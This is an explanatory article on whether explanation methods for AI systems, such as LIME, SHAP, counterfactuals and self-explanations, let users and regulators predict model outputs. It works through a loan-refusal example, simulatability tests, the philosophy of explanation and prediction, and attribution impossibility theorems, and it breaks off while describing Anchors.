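# Do explanations of AI systems make their outputs predictable for users and regulators?

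## What AI explanations are and how prediction is tested

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that develops explanation methods, which are procedures for showing people why a system produced a particular output or how the system works in general. The field goes back to the 1970s and the study of expert systems, programs whose hand-written rules grew too complicated for their users to follow. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates its revival to 2016. By then, neural networks, which learn their rules from data, had spread widely, and the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which made explanation a legal concern.

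Much of the interest in explanation methods comes from the expectation that someone who understands why a system gave one output should be able to predict what it will do with the next input. Researchers can test this, but the test depends on the kind of explanation the person receives.

### Five ways to explain one refusal

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used a public set of 32,581 loan applications to build a model that estimates a borrower's chance of default. The applicant in their worked example is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 a year, has no earlier default on file and wants to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The model estimated a 94% risk of default, above its cut-off of about 36% for classing someone as a likely defaulter. Suppose that a lender using the model therefore refuses the loan.

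A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Pratama and Tseng averaged the results of two common attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. Loan size (+0.33) and renting (+0.12) raised the applicant's estimated risk, while venture purpose (−0.07), income (−0.06) and age (−0.01) lowered it. These scores show the applicant what weighed most, but not what would have led to approval, because the decision depends on which side of a cut-off the estimated risk falls. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a refusal in which income and loan amount carry the largest weights. Changing one of them might be enough for approval, both might have to change, or even changing both might fail.

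A rule gives conditions under which the model produces a certain output. For this applicant, the rule might be that the model refuses anyone who rents and asks for more than half a year's income. (This rule is invented for illustration, as are the similar cases and the $40,000 loan below.) A rule also applies to other people, so the applicant could try it on a friend's application. Its value depends on how many applications it covers.

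An explanation can also cite similar past cases. The applicant might learn that the lender also turned down three earlier renters who each wanted to borrow about a year's income. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, an IBM Research guide to explanation methods, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) recommend this kind of explanation for the loan officer, who wants to check whether the system's recommendation is justified. Such an explanation doesn't show which of the shared features mattered.

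The same guide recommends giving the refused applicant an explanation that shows what to change. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "If you had asked for $40,000, you would have got the loan." In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant who earned £30,000 would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Several counterfactuals can be true for the same person, and some involve more than one change. In an example from *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), the applicant needs both a higher income and a higher account balance. A program can find such changes by altering inputs and recording the outputs, without access to the model's workings.

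Finally, the lender could have had a language model score the application and asked it for its reasons. A language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output is called a self-explanation. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three openly available language models for a repayment probability and a short explanation, and checked the explanations against feature attributions. A chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, raises the same question of whether the text matches the model's computation.

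### Models a person can read, and models that need explaining

A lender can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a model that people can read directly. FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, once ran a contest for explainable credit models. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that the winning entry was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. It consisted of two rules with three conditions each, which an applicant could work through by hand.

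Most current models do not allow that. A black-box model is one whose inner workings are hidden from its users or too complex for them to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, stresses that even a simple formula is a black box to everyone else if a company keeps it secret. People who use black-box models usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the output. The attribution, the similar cases and the counterfactual in the credit case are all post-hoc.

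Rudin argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use readable models for important decisions instead of relying on post-hoc explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could fully replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. Rudin also denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate, and the FICO contest supports this. Pratama and Tseng's data look less favourable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.87 at ranking defaulters above other borrowers, while their combined model scored 0.95. But a better readable model than logistic regression might close part of the gap.

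The boundary between the two groups is also less clear than their names suggest. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A deep decision tree or a weighted sum of thousands of terms fails that standard, although both belong to families of models that people call interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps this older sense of the word and limits the depth of its decision trees for that reason. Elsewhere, "simulatable" now has a broader meaning that also covers black boxes.

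### Faithful, plausible, or useful for prediction

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output, while plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They warn that when a judge relies on an explanation, the worst case may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. Simulatability, in the broader sense, is how well someone can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. An explanation is useful for prediction if it improves that ability.

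The credit case shows that an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others. Pratama and Tseng gave the attribution scores to a small language model, separate from the scoring model, and had it write a rationale. The text was fluent and gave the right risk level. However, it said the applicant's age, income and venture purpose raised the estimated risk, when the attributions showed that all three lowered it, and it left out the size of the loan. An applicant who believed it might ask for $92,000 for another purpose and expect a better answer. If the attributions are right, that change would remove a factor that had lowered the estimated risk. This is a single audited case, so it gives no error rate. The attributions are also only estimates, since SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently.

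An explanation can also be faithful but useless. According to their published settings, the tree-based parts of the scoring model contain 1,650 decision trees. A complete printout of these trees would be faithful, but no applicant could predict anything from it.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs without being faithful to the model. The lender's internal loan grade is the second most influential input to the scoring model, while the interest rate ranks twelfth out of seventeen. Since the grade determines the interest rate, a rule such as "applicants with high interest rates get refused" could match many outputs even though the model barely uses the rate. The rule would stop working if the lender changed its rates. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, where a stand-in model could correctly predict another model's risk ratings from a person's race, although the original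 uses only age and criminal record, which correlate with race.

Researchers distinguish faithfulness from simulatability in different ways. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model does the predicting. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses improved prediction as its measure of faithfulness. The interest-rate rule would do well on that measure if the test applications predated the price change. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is faithful everywhere and recommend asking how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

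### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Two tests of simulatability are in common use, and both go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, such as whether it will approve or refuse a new applicant. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after the input changes. For example, they see that the model refused an applicant who asked for $92,000, then predict its decision if the applicant asks for $60,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed asking people what to change to get a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) turned this into a prediction task because it is easier to run with many people.

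The person or AI model that makes the guesses is the predictor. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the counterfactual test in two phases. Write *x* for the original input, *y* for the model's output, *x′* for the changed input and *e* for the explanation. The predictor first guesses the output for *x′* from (*x*, *y*, *x′*), then guesses again from (*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*). Only the explanation differs. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

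simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, since a predictor who is already right 90% of the time can improve by ten points at most. Here are two made-up tests of 100 changed applications each:

| Test | Right without explanations | Right with explanations | Gain | Share of possible gain |
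|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 60 | 70 | 10 points | 25% |
| Easy cases | 90 | 95 | 5 points | 50% |

Which of the two tests ranks higher depends on the column. The last column is less stable when the baseline is high, because a few lucky guesses then make a large difference. A negative gain means the explanations misled the predictor.

Prediction accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Pratama and Tseng's model classed 1,098 of 6,517 test applicants as likely defaulters, so someone who answered "approve" every time would match it on 83% of applications without reading any explanations. Someone who ignored the model but was good at spotting defaulters would do better still, since the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal deal with this by including equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, for each of its two outputs. They also require an answer on every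 item, so that an explanation method cannot score well by covering only a few easy inputs.

The explanation must also not reveal the output the predictor is asked for. "Refused because the loan is too large" states the output, and a LIME explanation normally displays the model's predicted probability. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explain one set of examples and ask about another. People first study examples with the model's outputs and predict its outputs for new inputs. They then study the same examples again, with explanations added, and repeat the predictions. The counterfactual test is safer because the predictor already knows the original output, but an explanation can still reveal the answer if, for example, it states that the model would approve the application at $60,000 and the question is about $60,000.

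*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) corrects for leaks after the fact. An explanation leaks if a predictor can guess the output from the explanation alone. The method calculates the gain in prediction accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the plain average of the two. Suppose 80 explanations out of 100 leak and produce a gain of 20 points, while the other 20 produce none. The raw gain is 16 points and the adjusted gain is 10. The adjustment stops the leaking group from dominating the result just because it is larger. Leaking does not make an explanation bad, and most explanations that people write leak too.

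The choice of changed inputs matters as much as the scoring. Mayne and colleagues point out that altering one feature at a time misses how features combine, and that random edits can describe people who could not exist. Changes that are too large test the predictor's general knowledge of the model's beliefs instead of the explanation. Their test uses real records that differ from the original in at most two features.

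### What users and regulators want to predict

Users want to predict the system's output in the next case. A loan applicant wants to know what would happen if they reapplied for a smaller loan, which is close to a counterfactual simulation. A loan officer wants to predict the output for the next application, which is a forward simulation. Local explanations, which explain single outputs, can be enough for both if they also hold for the case the user wants to predict.

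A regulator has to ask about all applicants, and so needs a global explanation, which covers the system's behaviour in general. Local explanations cannot simply be combined into a global one. Income lowered the estimated risk for our applicant, but across 100 applications that Pratama and Tseng explained, income moved the estimate in its more common direction only 53 times, so generalising from one case would be wrong for nearly half of the others.

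Average accuracy also hides errors on rare cases. If five applicants in a test of 1,000 ask for a full year's income, a predictor can be wrong about all five and still score 99.5%. Small differences between applicants can matter too. When Pratama and Tseng altered the inputs by about 1%, the estimated risk moved by 8 percentage points on average and by as much as 33. Regulators cannot test every input. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail, which is one of their reasons for wanting explanations.

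A simulation test covers only the version of a system that the researchers tested, but lenders retrain models, move cut-offs and reprice loans. Beaudouin and colleagues count explanations as one input to holding a firm accountable, alongside traceability and auditability, which generally require the firm to keep logs of what its system did. A regulator with those logs can at least check whether an earlier explanation still fits more recent refusals.

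## Whether explaining an output is the same as being able to predict it

Philosophers of science debated the link between explanation and prediction long before the question arose for AI. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that the two share one logical form. In their account, an explanation is an argument whose premises are general laws and statements of the particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes the event. The premises must be true and testable, they must logically entail the conclusion, and the derivation must depend on at least one law.

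"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Both movements follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer.

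Hempel and Oppenheim saw only a practical difference between explaining an event and predicting it, because the same premises can serve for both. When we explain an event, we already know it happened and look for the premises, whereas a prediction starts from the premises and derives the event before it happens. On this view, an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises could have served to predict the event. Many everyday explanations fail this standard. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" leaves out the laws and most of the conditions, so nobody could have predicted the accident from it.

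In the credit case, the invented rule that the model refuses anyone who rents and asks to borrow more than half a year's income has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted. The rule entails a refusal when combined with the facts that an applicant rents and asks to borrow a full year's income. The feature attribution is more like the blown tyre, because it gives no general law by which a refusal follows from the applicant's circumstances.

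Michael Scriven, a leading critic of this account, thought that explanations could be complete without laws. *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon's history of the debate, illustrates this view with a car radiator that burst because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a freezing night. For Scriven, the law that water expands when it freezes justifies this explanation if someone doubts it, but the explanation is complete without it. The dispute makes little practical difference to a loan applicant. Even if "because the loan was too large" is a complete explanation, the applicant needs the general rule to predict the decision on a smaller loan.

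### Counterexamples in both directions

The thesis makes two claims: every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

Scriven's best-known counterexample to the claim that whatever explains an event could also have predicted it is paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a patient's earlier syphilis explains it. But only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should predict that the patient will not. Scriven also cited evolutionary biology, which he thought could explain past evolution without predicting future evolution.

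Salmon concluded that paresis does not refute the 1948 thesis, which covered only explanations that entail their conclusions. If the premises entail an event, anyone who has them in time can predict it. But paresis counts against a broader version that also covers explanations that make an event probable. A defender could reply that "because of syphilis" is incomplete, like the blown tyre, since it omits whatever separates the patients who develop paresis from the rest. That reply assumes that such a factor exists. In radioactive decay, which physicists usually regard as irreducibly random, there may be no such factor.

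The claim that predictions explain what they predict is harder to defend. A sharp fall in a barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. Sailors could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton explained how the moon causes them. People can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the sun's angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

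Many philosophers of science treat explanation and prediction as two goals that may compete, according to *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009). *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), which applies this literature to explainable AI, concludes that explanation and prediction must have different logical structures.

### Understanding a model as being able to predict it

Some researchers in explainable AI define understanding in terms of prediction. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue that a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, is interpretable because a person can build a mental model of it and predict its output for any input. More generally, they hold that people understand a model's rules if the rules they have inferred let them predict its outputs correctly. Liking an explanation, or agreeing with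 the evidence it highlights, is not enough. Colin and colleagues tested explanation methods by this standard with 1,150 people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose simulation tests this approach builds on, defined interpretability more broadly, as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. They suggested several ways to measure it, including forward simulation, asking people which of two explanations is better, and checking whether experts do their real work better with an explanation.

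The barometer shows a weakness in the prediction view, because someone who watches only the needle may predict storms well without understanding the weather. Their prediction would fail if someone pushed the needle down by hand, since no storm would follow. Similarly, the interest-rate rule in the credit case can predict the model's output without explaining it, because the model relies far more on the loan grade that determines the rate.

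Forward simulation with ordinary applications would not expose that rule, because the interest rate and the grade normally move together. Counterfactual simulation can expose it, provided that the changed applications alter the interest rate and leave the grade alone. Changed cases taken from real records would not, since rate and grade move together there too. Predicting a model's outputs is therefore better evidence of understanding the model when the test separates inputs that normally go together.

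A rule can also predict correctly while including a condition that makes no difference. In an example Salmon discusses, someone casts a spell over table salt, which then dissolves in water. All salt under the spell dissolves, but only because all salt does. Similarly, "the model refuses renters who lack a full year's income and apply on a Tuesday" could be true of every Tuesday application, but it would wrongly encourage applicants to come back on Wednesday.

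Paresis raises a different problem, because a predictor can understand more without being more accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have latent untreated syphilis, and 25 of those 100 will develop paresis. A predictor who doesn't know which patients have syphilis does best by answering "no paresis" for everyone, which is right for 975 patients. A predictor who does know should give the same answers, because even the patients with syphilis have only a 25% risk. The two are equally accurate, although the second knows which 900 patients are safe from paresis.

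The difference appears when both predictors give probabilities. The first gives every patient 2.5%, while the second gives 25% to patients with syphilis and zero to everyone else. The average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for paresis, 0 for none) is 0.024 for the first and 0.019 for the second. A simulation test that asks only for yes-or-no answers could miss a similar improvement in someone's understanding of an AI system.

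Lipton objects more broadly that interpretability covers several aims, including trust, fairness, learning about causes, and informing people who make decisions. Predicting a model's outputs doesn't achieve all of these. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who learned the rule could predict the model's output for patients with asthma, but would also need to know about the hospitals' treatment to see that using the model to decide who gets urgent care would endanger these patients.

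### Babic's case against explaining black boxes

Boris Babic, of the University of Toronto, argues that post-hoc explanations do not provide understanding and are poor guides to a model's later behaviour. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues contrast them with readable models, in which the function that produces the output is also the explanation and is fixed in advance for all inputs. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on the Error Statistics blog, quotes the article as calling the apparent advantage of post-hoc explanations "fool's gold", because they need not be the actual reasons for the output or be causally related to those reasons.

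At a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic gave the example of a judge who refuses a prisoner parole and a court clerk who explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. If all prisoners wear orange, this reason would fit granting parole just as well. Babic also criticised LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a black box's behaviour around one input. More than one such rationale is possible, and the rationale can change when new data shift the boundary between the black box's decisions.

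Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, apply the argument to law. They call post-hoc methods "insincere-by-design" and argue that the law should not require explainability unless it meets conditions that current methods often don't meet and may be unable to meet. They prefer readable models where suitable, but accept that such models can perform worse.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They argue that it can improve users' functional understanding (roughly, their grasp of what the system does rather than how it computes its outputs), make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Lipton points out that people's explanations of their own decisions are also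 post-hoc, and can be informative without describing how the brain works.

The barometer partly supports this reply, since people can use it to predict storms even though it doesn't cause them. Rudin points out that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, but it can still predict most outputs, and only tests on new inputs can show how often it does. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives a lower bound on the error of such explanations, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program that computes them. The smallest achievable error never rises as the explanation becomes more complex. Babic's argument is strongest when an explanation doesn't indicate which other inputs it covers.

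### Predicting from a track record

People can also predict outputs without any explanation. Salmon gives the example of someone who has tried many figs from one tree, found them all tasteless, and warns a friend about the next one. The prediction is reasonable but uses no law. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly say that an AI system needs no explanation if it has worked well enough in real use or if its mistakes have no serious consequences. Their examples of systems that work without human intervention include postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

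At the panel, Babic compared AI systems to medicines, which patients take without knowing how they work in the body because they trust the regulatory process. Finale Doshi-Velez agreed that people currently place too much value on explanations of mechanisms. *The AI/ML Wars* discusses randomised controlled trials for high-risk uses. These trials would compare results with and without the system.

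Testing can also help estimate the risk of failure, even if the tester doesn't know how the system works. If a system failed in one out of 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

A system's track record lets users predict individual outputs only if they can tell what the right output would be. Anyone who can read the postcode on an envelope can predict what an accurate sorting machine will do with it. A loan applicant cannot predict a lender's decision this way, because nobody knows in advance who will default. The applicant can learn little more from the lender's record than the share of similar people the model approves.

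A good track record can also leave out important problems. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty, which people can measure, from incompleteness, where the developers' goals or tests omit something important. Lipton notes that we may trust a crime-forecasting model to be accurate but not to correct for racial bias in its training data. Accuracy tests would not reveal that bias if the data used to check the forecasts had the same bias.

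### What a perfect explanation still leaves open

Even a complete and true explanation of one output may not let a user predict the next one. The reasons vary from case to case, and so does what the user can still predict.

Language models usually pick each piece of text at random from weighted options, so the same question can produce different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* discusses a similar problem with radioactive decay. One response is to accept that physics explains the probability of a decay, but not why a particular atom decayed. Likewise, a perfect explanation of a language model could show that it has a 70% chance of approving an application. A user could then predict between 61 and 79 approvals in 100 independent runs and be right about 95% of the time. For any single run, the best guess would still be wrong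 30% of the time. This limit largely disappears if the operator sets the model to always pick the most likely option.

Wording creates a separate problem, because two questions that mean the same to a person are different inputs to the model and can get different answers. An explanation of the answer to one version applies to another only if it identifies which differences in wording matter. If it also includes a limit on how much they matter, it can be used to predict a range of answers. Otherwise, a tester can ask the question in 50 different ways and count how often the answer changes. This gives an estimate of how likely similar rewordings are to change the answer, but it comes from the test rather than the explanation.

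Small prediction errors accumulate with agents, which are AI systems that take many actions on their own to carry out a task. If a user can predict each action with 99% accuracy, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 100 actions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent's later actions also depend on what it encounters, such as an email reply that nobody has written yet, which an explanation of its first action cannot include. Users may be better able to predict limits on the result. For example, if an agent has no access to a bank account, they can predict that it will not spend the money there, whatever steps it takes, as long as the restriction holds. An explanation of how the agent pursues its task might also help them estimate how likely it is to finish.

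If a model is simple enough to read, people can work out its output even for an unfamiliar input, though that output may be foolish. With a black box, an explanation based on familiar cases provides no sound basis for estimating how likely an output is, because nobody knows how often the explanation holds for the new kind of case. Lipton cites image classifiers that make mistakes after changes too small for people to see. Sometimes the only range that is certain is too wide to be useful, such as a default risk between 0 and 100%.

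Finally, an update can replace the model that the explanation described. Predicting the new version's outputs requires knowing how the developer trained it. Lipton notes that for linear models, training provably leads to a single solution even on new data, which gives some confidence about retraining. Someone who had the new data could work out the new model, and someone who knew roughly how the data had changed might estimate a range for its outputs. There is no such guarantee for modern neural networks, so the best guide may be the record of earlier updates. If each of the last four updates changed between 1% and 3% of the decisions on a fixed set of test cases, a similar share is a reasonable guess for the next, unless the developer makes a larger change.

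## What the main methods imply about unseen inputs

LIME, SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual search, all widely used post-hoc methods, run the model on altered versions of an input, so their explanations contain some information about other inputs. How much a user can infer from an explanation depends on the method and on what the user already knows about the model.

Two made-up models show the differences. Both take two independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Model A outputs 1 when the features are equal and 0 otherwise. Model B outputs the average of the two features.

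| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a user sees the input (1, 1), the output 1 and an explanation, and wants to predict the output if both features change to 0. Model A would still output 1, but model B would output 0. The explanation can help the user predict this only if it differs between the two models.

### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

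Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a weighted sum around one input in four steps:

1. Rewrite the input as yes/no features that people can understand, such as whether a text contains a certain word.
2. Create many altered versions of the input and record the model's output for each.
3. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
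4. Fit a weighted sum of a few yes/no features to the outputs, so that errors on nearby versions count most.

The user receives the fitted coefficients, one for each feature. If *f* is the model, *g* the weighted sum, *z* an altered version and *z′* its yes/no form, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²)

*D* is the distance from the original input, and σ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.

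For tabular data, the default version of LIME is less local than its name suggests (the L stands for "local"). *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how it divides each numerical feature into four bins and picks a bin at random for each feature of each sample. A feature therefore leaves its original bin three times out of four, and only the weights keep the explanation local. The fitted sum also depends only on whether each value stayed in its bin. Suppose the top bin for loan size starts at $50,000. The coefficient for a $92,000 loan then describes the effect of leaving that bin, so it can't show whether asking for $60,000 would help.

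Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that LIME works well in simple cases. If the model is a weighted sum, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features a model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. For models built from decision trees, they found artefacts that can mislead users.

The kernel width can change the answer completely. Suppose LIME samples the four possible inputs of models A and B equally often and explains the output at (1, 1). Each feature then gets these coefficients:

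| Kernel width σ | Weight of a sample with one change | Weight with both changed | Coefficient in A | Coefficient in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Model B is a weighted sum, so LIME recovers it at any width. In model A, the same features look decisive at a narrow width and almost irrelevant at a wide one. Both results are reasonable, because changing one feature of (1, 1) lowers A's output from 1 to 0, but across all four inputs neither feature raises the output on average. At a width of about 0.95, both models get coefficients of 0.50, so a user who sees only the coefficients cannot tell them apart. The narrow explanation also fails further from (1, 1). At a width of 0.5, the fitted sum gives −0.93 for (0, 0), where A's output is 1.

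Researchers have found the same sensitivity in practice. *s-LIME* (2022) reports that LIME for tables uses a kernel width of 0.75 without a stated reason, and that all of LIME's coefficients for a wine classifier fell to zero at a width of 0.1. According to *BayLIME* (2020), changing the kernel settings can easily reverse an explanation. *OptiLIME* (2020) shows that a wider kernel makes repeated explanations more consistent but less faithful to the model. The choice of width matters most near the boundary between two outputs. In an example from *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), the coefficients changed considerably with the width for inputs near a boundary but stayed stable for an input far from any boundary. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is still no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width when the model's true structure is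 unknown.

Even with a good kernel width, LIME doesn't show users where its explanation stops applying. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. LIME's explanation for a sentence containing "not bad" might lead a reader to expect "not" to count in a film's favour in other sentences too, which would be wrong for "not good".

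### SHAP and the two models

SHAP divides the difference between a model's output and its average output among the features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee based it on Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its players.

The calculation starts from the average output over the data, called the base value. It then reveals the input's features one at a time. After each step, it averages the output over the features that are still hidden and credits the change to the feature it has just revealed. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. With *M* features, feature *i* gets the score

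φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only the features in *S* are known. For the input (1, 1), these averages are:

| Known features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In model A, a feature gets no credit if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes last, which averages to 1/4. In model B, it gets 1/4 either way. The user therefore sees the same explanation for both models, a base value of 1/2 plus 1/4 for each feature, which adds up to the output of 1. But if both features change to 0, A still outputs 1 and B outputs 0, so the user can't tell from the explanation which output to expect. The scores also don't give the effect of changing a single feature, which lowers the output by 1 in A and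 by 1/2 in B.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. These properties make SHAP a principled way to divide one output among the features, but none of them requires the scores to predict the output when the input changes.

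The scores do support predictions when the model is a weighted sum of independent features. Each score is then the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, so someone who knows the average can work out the weight and predict the effect of any change. This doesn't work if the feature's value is exactly average. Income, for example, would score zero for an applicant with average income, even if it had the largest weight in the model.

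SHAP calculations often treat features as independent when they aren't. In the credit case, the calculation would combine good loan grades with high interest rates, although the lender sets the rate by the grade. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, analyse an extreme case in which two features are always equal in real data. The SHAP scores there depend partly on the model's outputs for unequal pairs, which never occur. Models with identical outputs on all real cases can therefore have different scores, and the scores may give no information about real cases beyond the output itself.

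### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem in the two-model example extends to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

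A model that scores applicants on income alone shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose it scores one applicant 20 points above the average. By completeness, income gets an attribution of +20, whether a small raise would increase, reduce or not change the applicant's score. The average depends on the model's outputs for people with very different incomes, so the attribution mixes the model's behaviour at those incomes with its behaviour near the applicant's own income, which is what the applicant asks about.

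The theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the current one, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user asks about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition. The two-model example illustrates the result, but the theorems do not strictly cover it because its features have only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

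Under these assumptions, the family contains a model for every combination of score and behaviour near the input. Suppose a user must decide from the score alone whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output. The user's worst-case chances of recognising an increase and of recognising a decrease add up to at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves. So a positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers had concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria did not affect patients' survival.

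This is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still work well on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues first studied a family of very simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a randomly chosen *a*, and proved that at one input the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests, both at identifying which direction would raise the output and at finding the features to which the model was most sensitive. LIME and simple gradients, which give the model's slope at the input, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.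 These were small networks, but the results are evidence that the theorems are relevant beyond contrived models.

The theorems do not cover every case. Attribution methods generally recover weighted sums correctly, and a gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change. A user can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a known limit on how sharply the output can change with the inputs, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. A lender could run such a test, but a loan applicant usually could not.

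### Precision and coverage in Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues developed Anchors to make clear where an explanation applies. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, and when the rule holds, the model almost always gives the same output. One model predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would turn out bad. An anchor for its bad-loan predictions was a credit score of 649 or lower. An anchor for its good-loan predictions was a score between 649 and 699 combined with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

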